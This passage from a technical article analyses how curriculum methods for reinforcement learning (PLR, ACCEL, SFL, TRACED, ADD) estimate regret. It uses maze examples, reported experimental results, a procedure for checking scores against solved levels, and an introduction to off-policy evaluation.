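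Parker-Holder and colleagues state the key assumption that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level gives another high-regret level. This doesn't always hold in mazes. One extra wall in a narrow corridor can seal off the cheese and drop the regret to 0. In that case the scores described below drop too, at least once the critic has adjusted, and the program correctly discards the level. It is worse when an edit raises the regret but lowers the score. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese half the time, and an edit moves the cheese into a side corridor that the mouse never enters. The regret rises from 0.5 to 1, but the score that ACCEL uses falls to 0, so the program discards the level with the higher regret.

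### From an episode to a score

The scores start from the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. This is the reward on one step plus the critic's prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the current state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the critic predicts 0.5 before a move and 0.8 after it, with no reward in between and no discounting, the TD error is +0.3. A standard estimate of the advantage at step $t$ adds up all the TD errors from then on, with shrinking weights:

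$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k.$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ and without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return from step $t$ onward minus the prediction at step $t$. Smaller values give more weight to the critic's predictions and less to the actual outcome. Mead and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so a surprise 50 steps ahead counts for only 6% of its size. The calculations below use $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting.

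The original PLR used the *absolute value loss*, the average size of the advantages regardless of sign:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big|\hat{A}_t\big|.$$

The 2020 paper by Jiang and colleagues offers this as a measure of how much the agent can still learn from a level, not of regret. The 2021 paper notes that it does not generally correspond to regret and that it can push training toward policies whose results vary a lot. It proposes two replacements. *Positive value loss* (PVL) keeps only the pleasant surprises:

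$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\big(\hat{A}_t,\,0\big).$$

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the critic's predictions with the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, $R_{\max}$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues built a fourth score on their lower bound for levels without chance events, in which the agent repeats its moves up to some point and then carries on as usual. If $V$ is the agent's exact value, the best obtainable value is at least

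$$V^{\max}_T(s_0) = \max_{0\le t\le T}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big).$$

The entry for $t=0$ is $V(s_0)$, the agent's own value at the start. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$G(\pi;\theta) \;\ge\; V^{\max}_T(s_0) - V(s_0).$$

In practice they have to use the critic's predictions, and a maximum over many of these tends to pick out one that is too high. Looking only $n$ steps ahead makes this less likely, although it can also miss a later improvement. The prediction at the start may be wrong too, so they replace it with an estimate that uses what the agent went on to do, which is less biased but noisier. Starting from step $t$, this gives

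$$\hat{G}^{(n)}_t = V^{\max}_n(s_t) - \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\Big).$$

This is how far the agent's prospects have fallen from their peak within $n$ steps. If they never rose above their level at step $t$, it equals the negative of the $n$-step advantage, hence the name *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA). The score averages this quantity over $n$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, and then over all steps of the episode.

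The last step sets the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level. This keeps impossible mazes from scoring high when the critic's value estimates are too high. Mead and colleagues call a level the agent has never solved "approximately unsolvable", because it is often intractable to determine whether a complex level can be solved.

The four scores treat the same level differently. In a small example, the mouse makes three moves, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 in the states the mouse passes through. The last move succeeds 40% of the time. The mouse has solved the level before, so $R_{\max} = 1$.

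| Score | Mouse wins this time | Mouse fails this time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| PVL | 0.43 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MNA, full episode | 0 | 0.67 |

When the mouse fails, its prospects peak at 0.8 and end at 0. The fall is 0.8 from the first state, 0.8 from the second and 0.4 from the third, for an average of 0.67.

PVL counts only outcomes that are better than the agent expected, and MNA counts only those that are worse. Mead and colleagues criticize PVL for this, because an agent should do worse than it expects on a hard level. But the difference largely disappears over many episodes. If the critic is accurate, advantages average to zero, so the positive and negative ones cancel out. PVL would therefore have the same average if it counted the size of the negative advantages instead. The remaining difference is that MNA measures each shortfall from the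 highest point the agent had reached.

### What the scores measure when the critic is exact

In a solvable level without chance events, where the mouse either earns a reward of 1 or gets nothing, the best obtainable value is 1. If the mouse succeeds at rate $p$, its true regret is $1-p$, and an exact critic predicts a value of $p$ at the start.

If the mouse wins, the advantage at the start is $1-p$. If it fails, the advantage is $-p$, which PVL counts as 0. The expected PVL at the start is therefore

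$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,(1-p).$$

This is the variance of the outcome, which other researchers call learnability and use to choose training levels directly. PVL also equals the true regret multiplied by the success rate. It therefore captures 90% of the regret of a mouse that succeeds nine times in ten, 1% of the regret of a mouse that succeeds once in a hundred, and none of the regret of a mouse that always fails. The absolute value loss counts the failures as well and comes to $2p(1-p)$.

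After the first success, MaxMC at the start is $1-p$, exactly the true regret. Before it, the formula gives $-p$, which we again replace with 0. After $N$ attempts, the mouse has succeeded at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected score is

$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)(1-p).$$

The table gives the values at the start of the level. The last row is for a lottery, a level that every policy wins with probability 0.1.

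| Level | True regret | Absolute value loss | PVL | Expected MaxMC after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, $p = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, $p = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Solvable, $p = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, $p = 0.9$ | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Lottery, $p = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

PVL gets the order of the solvable levels badly wrong. It puts the level that the mouse has nearly mastered far above the one where it nearly always fails, although the second has about ten times the regret. MaxMC does better on average, but its score of 0.39 in the second row is an average over two very different cases. With probability 0.39, the mouse has succeeded at least once and the score is 0.99, which is exactly right. Otherwise the score is 0.

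MaxMC depends heavily on the number of attempts. After 50 attempts, the expected score is highest for levels with a success rate of about 8%. After one attempt, the expected score is $p(1-p)$, the same as for PVL. The program decides after one episode whether to store a new level, so MaxMC has no advantage over PVL in that decision. A level with a 1% success rate has a 99% chance of scoring 0 at that point.

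The ranking is also noisy when each score comes from a single episode. In the level with $p = 0.5$, PVL at the start is 0.5 if the mouse won its last attempt and 0 if it lost. In the level with $p = 0.9$, it is 0.1 after a win and 0 after a loss. The easier level ranks higher whenever the mouse won there and lost in the harder one, which happens 45% of the time.

The first row is the stocked maze again, where the mouse never enters the corridor that leads to the cheese. All three scores are 0, as they would be in the empty maze. Jiang and colleagues (2020) treat this as a strength for training. On levels far beyond the agent's ability, every attempt fails, so the critic learns to predict failure and its errors are small. The errors are large on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Jiang and colleagues argue that the agent should practice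 on these levels, where it can pick up skills that later help on harder ones. This scoring may well suit training, but it is useless for finding levels where the agent fails completely.

### What Maximised Negative Advantage adds

If a single move decides the level, full-episode MNA and PVL have the same average score at the start. The mouse fails with probability $1-p$, and its value then falls from $p$ to 0, so the expected MNA score is also $p(1-p)$.

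The score is higher than PVL when success takes several decisions. Suppose there are two forks, the mouse picks a side at random at each, and one wrong turn means it fails. Its chance of success starts at 0.25. Half the time it turns the wrong way at the first fork, and its chance drops from 0.25 to 0. A quarter of the time it passes the first fork, which raises its chance to 0.5, but turns the wrong way at the second, and its chance drops from 0.5 to 0. The expected score is ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.19 for PVL. The true regret is 0.75.

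With ten such forks, MNA is about 0.005 and PVL about 0.001, while the true regret is above 0.99. With an exact critic, the expected full-episode score at the start lies between $p(1-p)$ and $p\ln(1/p)$ for any layout, so it goes to 0 as $p$ does. The rule for unsolved levels lowers the score further by keeping it at 0 until the first success. In the maze with ten forks, the mouse has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in its first 50 attempts.

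MNA therefore gives more weight than PVL to levels where the agent makes some progress and then fails. But it still has the problem in the first row. Where the agent never succeeds, the rule sets the score to 0, so the stocked maze and the empty maze again get the same score.

### What averaging over the episode does

The values so far are for the start of the level, but the formulas average over all steps, so the scores can depend heavily on when the agent makes its mistakes. Suppose an episode always lasts ten moves and the mouse turns the right way at a single fork 70% of the time. Its regret is 0.3 wherever the fork comes. If the fork comes at the last move, the outcome is uncertain until the end and PVL is 0.21. If the fork comes at the first move, the outcome is settled for the other nine, where every advantage is 0, and PVL is only a tenth as large, 0.021. Full-episode MNA changes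 in the same way.

MaxMC averages 0.3 in both cases, and that average changes only if episodes differ in length. For example, if the fork comes first, a win takes five moves and a failure lasts 50, MaxMC averages 0.34. The average rises because the critic predicts 0 in almost every state of the failed episodes.

MaxMC has a worse problem when rewards arrive before the last step. In a hall with ten crumbs worth 0.1 each, a mouse that eats one crumb on every move plays perfectly, so its regret is 0 and its best return is 1. The critic predicts only the reward still to come, so its predictions fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and eventually 0.1. The average gap between the best return and these predictions is 0.45, even though the regret is 0. Mead and colleagues conclude that MaxMC only works where the reward comes at the last step. For tasks with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues used only the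 prediction at the start in their 2021 paper, which gives the correct score of 0 in this example.

### Levels decided by luck

In the lottery, as with the door that opens at random, no policy can do better than the mouse. But MaxMC stays near 0.9 after the mouse's first win, so the program ranks the lottery above a level where the mouse could double its success rate. PVL is 0.09 for the lottery, the same as for a solvable level with $p = 0.9$. If a single draw decides the outcome, MNA is also 0.09 after the first win, because its lower bound holds only in levels without chance events.

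Practice cannot lower any of these scores. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2020 that replay could collapse onto a few levels unless a level's score declines as the agent visits it more often. A store ranked by MaxMC can fill up with lotteries, which stay at the top while the agent masters the other levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes two ways that wrong estimates of regret mislead a curriculum. The first is this one, in which some levels get too much attention because the agent does poorly there by chance. The second is that some informative levels get no attention.

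Averaging more episodes does not help, because the problem is what the scores measure. To tell a lottery from a level that takes skill, the program could have the agent repeat the exact moves of its winning episode. The repeat wins every time in a level without chance events, but only one time in ten in the lottery.

### When the critic is wrong

A critic that has seen few episodes on a level has to guess from levels that look similar. Suppose a single move decides the level and the critic predicts $v$ at the start instead of the true success rate $p$. With full-episode returns and $v$ between 0 and 1, the expected scores at the start are $p(1-v)$ for PVL, $p(1-v)+(1-p)v$ for the absolute value loss, $1-v$ for MaxMC after the first success, and $(1-p)v$ for MNA. Here are the results for a solvable level with $p = 0.9$ and a true regret of 0.1:

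| Critic predicts | Absolute value loss | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (too low) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 (exact) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 (too high) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the critic's value estimates are too low, PVL and MaxMC are well above the true regret. This is most likely in levels that look hard but are easy for the agent. For example, if the mouse always wins but the critic predicts 0.5, the regret is 0, while PVL, MaxMC and the absolute value loss are all 0.5. These errors shrink as the critic trains on the level, so they matter most when the program scores a new level for the first time.

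When the agent is already good, even a slightly low prediction makes PVL exceed the true regret. With $p = 0.9$, this happens for any prediction below about 0.89. For success rates up to one half, PVL never exceeds the regret for any prediction between 0 and 1.

MNA, by contrast, rises when the critic's predictions are too high. If the mouse always fails a level but the critic still predicts 0.6, both MNA and the absolute value loss would be 0.6, whether or not the level is solvable. The rule for unsolved levels changes the MNA score to 0, which is correct only if the level is impossible.

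In a win-or-lose level, the rule can also give a lower bound on regret, even with a bad critic. This requires keeping the critic's predictions between 0 and 1 and using full-episode returns. A winning episode ends at its peak, so it adds 0 to the score at the start, and a losing episode adds at most 1. The expected score is therefore at most $1-p$, which is the true regret if the mouse has won at least once and nothing in the level is random. The argument fails for the shorter windows that Mead and colleagues mix in, because a faulty prediction can dip in the middle of a winning episode.

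### When a score is a bound

Jiang and colleagues, who introduced PVL and MaxMC in 2021, describe PVL as "highly biased" because it measures the agent against its own current policy, and say that MaxMC removes some of the bias. They also say that MaxMC's estimates no longer depend on the current policy. This overstates the improvement, because the critic's prediction still depends on that policy, as it should, and the best return depends on what every earlier version of the agent happened to try. Two years later, Jiang wrote that researchers choose among these scores largely by how well they work in practice and lack a principled understanding of the trade-offs.

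Part of that understanding follows from the calculations above. The conditions in the table apply to expected scores at the start of a level, with undiscounted full-episode returns.

| Score | A lower bound on regret if | An upper bound on regret if |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | No general guarantee: even with an exact critic, it is too low for success rates below one half and too high above | No general guarantee |
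| PVL | The level has no chance events, and the critic is exact or too high | No general guarantee |
| MaxMC | The level has no chance events, and the critic is exact or too high | The best return seen is at least the best obtainable value, and the critic is exact or too low |
| MNA | The level has no chance events, and the critic is exact; in win-or-lose levels, also with an inexact critic whose predictions stay between 0 and 1 | No general guarantee |

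PVL and MaxMC are lower bounds under these conditions because the agent could repeat any recorded return, and a critic that overestimates returns only makes the estimated gap smaller.

MaxMC is the only one of the four that can be an upper bound on regret. In a win-or-lose level, it becomes one after the first success, because no policy can do better than always winning. This holds for the lottery too, where the bound of 0.9 is valid but far above the regret of 0. If the level also has no chance events and the critic is exact, the upper and lower bounds coincide, so MaxMC equals the regret.

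Anyone relying on these bounds can check the critic by running the agent on the level many times and comparing its average return with the critic's prediction. Better still, the average can replace the prediction in MaxMC, which removes the critic's error and leaves only sampling noise. It is much harder to check whether the best return seen is the best obtainable if the agent has never won the level.

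## What happened when the scores were tested

PVL and MaxMC came into use in 2021, and for about three years most researchers assumed that they followed true regret closely enough. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption and found that both scores tend to rise with the agent's success rate, which is nearly the opposite of what a regret score should do.

### 2,500 robot levels

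The test used a simulated wheeled robot that must drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses obstacles within 6 meters, the direction of the goal and its own speed, but it has no map. Rutherford and colleagues took their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate. They ran the agent again on every level, in ten parallel copies, and compared the average scores with the success rates.

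The correlation with success rate, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. The absolute value loss had almost no correlation, at 0.07. Rutherford and colleagues report p-values of 10⁻²⁵¹ for MaxMC and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵ for PVL. With so many levels, p-values this small rule out chance but don't show that the correlations are strong. Both are moderate, since a straight line through the success rates accounts for 37% of the variation in MaxMC and 26% in PVL.

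They also compared the scores with learnability, $p(1-p)$, which is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and PVL correlated weakly, with so much scatter that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as levels it was still learning.

### Why a correlation with success has the wrong sign

In a solvable win-or-lose level, the regret is $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of winning. A score that correlates at 0.61 with $p$ therefore correlates at −0.61 with regret. A program that trains on the highest-scoring levels will mostly pick levels where the agent has little left to gain.

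The robot levels don't fit this description exactly, because the robot's reward also depends on its speed and its distance from obstacles, although return and success were closely correlated. Some levels in the lowest bin may also have been impossible, in which case a low score is correct. But even if every level in that bin was impossible, the correlation between success rate and regret across all ten bins would be about −0.5, so a score that rises with success would probably still fall with regret.

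Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the critic to predict accurately how it will do. The formulas for a wrong critic support this. In the extreme case, a critic cannot tell levels apart and predicts 0.5 everywhere. PVL at the start of a level is then half the success rate, so it ranks the levels in exactly the wrong order. MaxMC is 0.5 in every level the agent has solved, and those are mostly levels with high success rates. The table shows the correlations between average score and success rate that the formulas imply for win-or-lose levels, spread evenly as in the experiment.

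| Score | With an exact critic | With a critic that always predicts 0.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | 0 | None, because the score is constant | 0.07 |
| PVL | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| MaxMC after ten attempts | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

The measured values for PVL and MaxMC lie between the two extremes, and MaxMC is close to the value for the uninformed critic.

MaxMC may have a second problem, which a better critic would not fix. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxMC's best return as undiscounted, while the critic predicts discounted returns. If this was also true in the robot experiment, MaxMC was too high even for perfect driving. The robot earns 4 points at the goal, and a goal 5 meters away takes about 50 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99, an exact critic predicts about 2.4 points at the start, which leaves a gap of about 1.6 even though the regret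 is 0. Levels that the robot never solves have no such gap, because their best return does not include the goal reward.

The levels stored during training show the same pattern. Rutherford and colleagues found that agents trained with PLR or ACCEL solved the levels in their stores between 84% and 97% of the time on average. The median learnability of these levels was 0.00. On random levels, the average success rate was 69% and the median was 99%, so most levels were already easy, but the agent always failed a sizable minority. The scores apparently kept out many of the levels that the agent failed, including impossible ones, but did little to find hard levels that it could learn from. According to Mead and colleagues, the two results are connected because PVL and MaxMC favor solvable levels, which in practice means favoring levels that the agent already solves.

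### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose to measure the success rate directly and train on the levels with the highest learnability. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works like this for a single robot:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, without learning.
2. Calculate the success rate $p$ and the learnability $p(1-p)$ of each level.
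3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train on levels drawn at random from these 100 for 50 updates of the agent, then start again.

The argument for $p(1-p)$ is that an agent needs some successes to learn from, which come at rate $p$, and room to improve, which is $1-p$. Rutherford and colleagues take the measure from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed that, in two simple learning problems, training on the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

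SFL thus computes roughly what PVL would measure at the start of a level if the critic made no errors and each level were played for more than one episode. On average, the agents solved the selected levels 59% of the time, and learnability was 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25.

The extra episodes add little training time because modern simulators can run thousands of levels in parallel and the agent does not learn from these episodes. Training a single-robot agent took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 minutes with PLR or ACCEL. The extra episodes would take much longer in a slow simulator or on a physical robot. The method also needs levels with a clear success or failure and no chance events. For example, a lottery that every policy wins half the time would get the highest learnability score, even though there is nothing to learn.

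### Testing agents on their own worst levels

Researchers usually test trained agents on a handful of levels designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and don't show how an agent does in the worst case, which is what minimizing the worst regret is meant to improve. Their test borrows a measure of risk from finance, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst α% of cases:

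1. Generate 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on these levels and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

The new episodes remove the bias that comes from selecting levels where the agent happened to be unlucky. Without them, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in every level would seem to succeed less than 60% of the time in its worst 1% of levels.

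On the worst levels, SFL did best with one robot, with four robots sharing a map, and in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes. It also beat PLR and random levels in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules change from task to task. With four robots, agents trained with SFL solved 8,284 of the 10,000 levels at least 90% of the time, compared with 7,096 for random levels, 6,843 for PLR with MaxMC and 4,943 for ACCEL. In this test, choosing levels by these regret scores was therefore worse than choosing them at random. The differences were small in Minigrid, where agents trained with SFL fell below 90% on 136 levels, compared with 180 for PLR with MaxMC and 357 for random levels.

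### A control with nearly true regret

These results could mean that regret is a bad guide for training, or only that PVL and MaxMC estimate it badly. To find out which, Rutherford and colleagues ran the SFL procedure with a different score, $1-p$, and gave it only solvable levels to choose from, where $1-p$ is close to the true regret. The table shows how many of the 10,000 single-robot test levels the agents failed, based on average solve rates over the training runs.

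| Levels chosen by | Solved less than 10% of the time | Solved less than 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly true regret, solvable levels only | 37 | 165 |
| SFL | 28 | 203 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 91 | 375 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 85 | 541 |
| Chance | 179 | 614 |

No other method matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. This is the paper's most informative result because it suggests that regret itself works well here and that the problem is in the estimates.

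SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, since it also tries thousands of new levels before each round of training. To isolate the effect of the score, Rutherford and colleagues swapped scores between the methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL or MaxMC, so the choice of score matters even when the rest of the procedure stays the same.

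The control also had information about which levels are solvable, which a training program normally lacks. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did poorly because it was highest for every impossible level. A program that has only failures to go on can't distinguish an impossible level from one with a regret of 1, as with the empty and the stocked maze.

One alternative is to score levels by $1-p$ but give 0 to levels that the agent has never solved. Rutherford and colleagues found that this did about as well as learnability for the robot but worse in XLand-Minigrid. Even a score that gives the same value to all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did better than PLR and ACCEL on the robot levels, though not as well as learnability. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping levels that the agent always wins or always loses. Dropping them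 is reasonable for training, but it means that the best training score in this study is 0 for every solvable level with the highest possible regret.

### Keys, doors and boxes

Mead and colleagues tested the scores in Minigrid mazes, to which they added a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the goal, so the agent must use the key. All eight test mazes required the key. They also tested the scores in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table shows the share of attempts at the test levels that succeeded, averaged over eight training runs.

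| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need the key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

In the key mazes, PLR with PVL did far worse than random levels. The same program solved 84% of attempts when only the score was changed, to Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Mead and colleagues call SFL's result poor, although 0.68 is still better than random levels and PLR with either of the older scores. They suggest that learnability misses something because it counts only the final outcome. An agent may fetch the key, reach the door and then fail, and MNA captures the drop in its chance of success.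 At a success rate of 5%, learnability is about 0.05. With an exact critic, MNA at the start of such a level can reach 0.15 if success takes many decisions, which moves the level up the ranking.

PAIRED also did very badly in the key mazes. Mead and colleagues attributed this to its two agents being equally unprepared for a locked door.

MNA was not the best score in every test. In Sokoban, ACCEL solved 51% of attempts with MaxMC and 21% with MNA, and SFL solved almost nothing. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. The possible ones are often hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when a large share of the levels with a score above 0 are hard. ACCEL may also have an advantage because it can add or remove one box at a time, which changes the difficulty gradually.

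### Adding a prediction error: TRACED

Cho and colleagues keep PVL and add a second quantity to it. Their method, TRACED, trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next, given its current observation and action. The estimate for an episode is

$$\widehat{G} = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t,a_t),$$

where $L$ is the prediction error at each step and $\alpha$ sets its weight. They reason that an agent may fall short because it misjudges how its actions change the world, which PVL does not capture. TRACED also estimates how much training on one level helps with others, from the average fall in the estimates of the replayed levels afterward. It ranks levels by a weighted sum of both quantities and otherwise works like ACCEL.

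Cho and colleagues report an average solve rate across twelve test mazes of 0.66 for TRACED and 0.54 for ACCEL after 10,000 updates. ACCEL reached 0.60 after 20,000 updates, and the version of PLR that learns only from replays reached 0.65. In a separate comparison of the parts, most of the gain came from the prediction error. Adding it alone to ACCEL raised the solve rate from 0.49 to 0.65, adding only the measure of benefit to other levels lowered it to 0.40, and adding both raised it to 0.70.

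It is much less clear whether the sum is a better estimate of regret. Cho and colleagues derive it by splitting regret into several parts, one of which is the error in an estimate of the *best* obtainable value. They identify this part with PVL, which instead uses a critic that predicts the value of the agent's current policy. The prediction error is also not in units of reward, so the sum cannot estimate the loss per episode. The prediction error can also be high where the regret is 0. If lights flicker at random in a maze that the mouse has mastered, the network will keep making errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that chance events can make the signal noisy. Like the other scores, the prediction error does not distinguish the stocked maze from the empty one.

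### A return critic that guides a level generator

ADD, a method that Chung, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an estimate of regret to build levels instead of ranking finished ones. It relies on a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a finished product through many small corrections. As Cho and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from random levels. A separate network, the return critic, learns to predict returns, and ADD estimates regret from those predictions. While the model generates a level, ADD calculates which small changes would raise the estimated regret and adjusts the level accordingly. This requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the level, and a score computed from finished episodes does not.

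For this to work, the estimate must depend on the level's layout. It could then, in principle, give the stocked and the empty maze different scores, which no score based only on the agent's record can do. But to be right about the stocked maze, the return critic would have to generalize from other levels where the agent did find cheese behind a bend. Optimizing against a learned estimate also tends to find levels where the estimate is too high.

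In Cho and colleagues' mazes, ADD had a solve rate of 0.28 after 10,000 updates, about half of ACCEL's. But ADD uses fewer environment steps per update. ADD reached 0.55 after about 82 million steps, while ACCEL reached 0.54 after 93 million.

### Better agents do not prove better estimates

Mead and colleagues and Cho and colleagues support their estimates mainly with the success of the agents they trained. That is the right evidence for judging a curriculum, but it is weak evidence that a score measures regret, because a score can produce good agents for other reasons. Learnability, for example, is 0 both for a mastered level and for a solvable level where the agent always fails, although only the second has regret. A score might also help because it increases the variety of levels or happens to introduce them in a useful order.

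Even exact regret can produce poor agents, as it did in the T-mazes, where most of the regret was irreducible. So although ACCEL does better with MNA in the key mazes and with MaxMC in Sokoban, we can't tell from the solve rates alone which score was closer to the true regret in either environment.

The correlations in the robot study are better evidence about the estimates, because Rutherford and colleagues compared the scores with success rates measured on the same levels. They did not compare the scores with regret computed by a solver, though this is possible in small mazes.

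### How to check a score against solved levels

The following procedure uses Minigrid mazes of 13 by 13 squares, but any environment with an exact solver would do.

1. **Solve the levels.** In Minigrid a turn costs a move, so the solver has to search over positions and directions, at most 13 × 13 × 4 = 676 states. With a key and a door there are three times as many, because the agent may have no key, hold the key or have opened the door. Calculate the best return with the same discount factor and time limit that apply to the agent. The agent sees only part of the maze, so the regret will include an irreducible part.

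2. **Choose two sets of levels.** A random sample shows how the score behaves in normal use, but may contain few hard levels. A second set should have many levels from each of four groups: mastered, sometimes solved, solvable but never solved, and impossible. Report results for the two sets separately, because a correlation can change a lot with the mix of levels.

3. **Measure the true regret.** Stop training, run the agent for at least 100 episodes on each level, and subtract its average return from the best return.

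4. **Compute the score on other episodes.** If the same episodes go into the score and the regret, luck affects both and distorts the comparison. Use as many episodes as the training program would, along with the critic and the record of best returns from that point in training. Then repeat the scoring several times. The average over repeats reveals the bias, and the spread reveals the noise.

5. **Match the comparison to the use.** For a number, calculate the average error in units of reward. For a ranking, compare the order of the levels and count how many of the 50 with the highest regret are among the 50 with the highest scores. For a flag, set a threshold and count false alarms and misses.

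6. **Look at the groups separately.** Suppose 600 levels have a regret of 0, 350 have 0.5 and 50 have 1, and a score is exact except that it gives the last 50 a 0. Its correlation with the true regret is 0.68, which looks respectable, but it misses all of the worst levels. The comparison between impossible levels and solvable ones that the agent has never solved matters most here.

7. **Replace one part at a time.** Put the agent's measured average return in place of the critic's prediction, then put the solver's best return in place of the best return seen. If MaxMC improves sharply after the first change, the critic was the main problem, as Rutherford and colleagues suspect. If it improves only after the second, the agent had not found the good routes.

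8. **Vary the size and the stage of training.** Repeat the check early and late in training, and on mazes of, say, 7, 13 and 21 squares across. Larger mazes make it less likely that the agent ever stumbles on the best route, so a score that agrees with the solver in small mazes may fail in large ones. If the agreement already drops between 7 and 13 squares, there is little reason to trust the score in environments too large to solve.

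## Estimating the best obtainable value from recorded data

When an environment is too large to solve, there are often records of past behavior, such as an earlier agent's logs or patients' treatment histories. Regret depends on the value of the best policy, but the records come from some other policy, which was probably worse. Estimating one policy's value from data that another produced is called *off-policy evaluation*. In principle, it can be used to estimate the best policy's value by evaluating every candidate policy from the records and taking the highest estimate. The main problem with the individual estimates is noise, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Taking the highest estimate then biases the result upward, even when each estimate is unbiased.

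### Three estimators

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded episodes so that they resemble the episodes of the policy of interest, the target policy. Write $\pi'$ for the target policy and $\mu$ for the policy that produced the data. An episode with return $R$ gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of $wR$ over all recorded episodes. An episode that the target policy would produce three times as often counts three times.

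Suppose a task has two actions and lasts 20 steps, and the recorded agent chose each action by flipping a coin. A deterministic target policy agrees with a recorded episode on all 20 steps about once in a million episodes (1 in 2²⁰). Importance sampling gives a matching episode a weight of 2²⁰ and all others a weight of 0. If the target policy always wins and a win is worth 1, then 10,000 episodes give an estimate of 0 about 99% of the time and of about 105 or more otherwise. The estimates average to 1, so importance sampling is unbiased here, but no single estimate is useful. The standard error is about 10, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 105 million episodes.

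The standard error depends heavily on how similar the two policies are. If the recorded agent had chosen the target policy's action 90% of the time, one episode in eight would match, and each matching episode would have a weight of about 8. The standard error from 10,000 episodes would then be 0.03.

Two simple changes can improve the estimate. The *per-decision* version weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices cannot affect it. A reward on the third step then counts whenever the first three actions match, with a weight of 8. This doesn't help when the reward arrives at the end. The *self-normalized* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which adds some bias but reduces variance. In the example, it gives the average return of the matching episodes, but 99% of the time there are no matching episodes to average.

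Importance sampling also requires *coverage*, meaning that the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. Without coverage, the estimate can be biased. In the stocked maze, where the mouse never enters the corridor with the cheese, every recorded episode gets a weight of 0 for a policy that does enter it, so the estimate is 0 even though the true value is 1.

The *direct method* fits a model to the data, either of the environment or of the return that follows each action under the target policy, and uses that model to estimate the policy's value. Its variance is usually much lower because it can combine pieces of different episodes. But errors in the model can make the estimate wrong, and more data of the same kind may not help.

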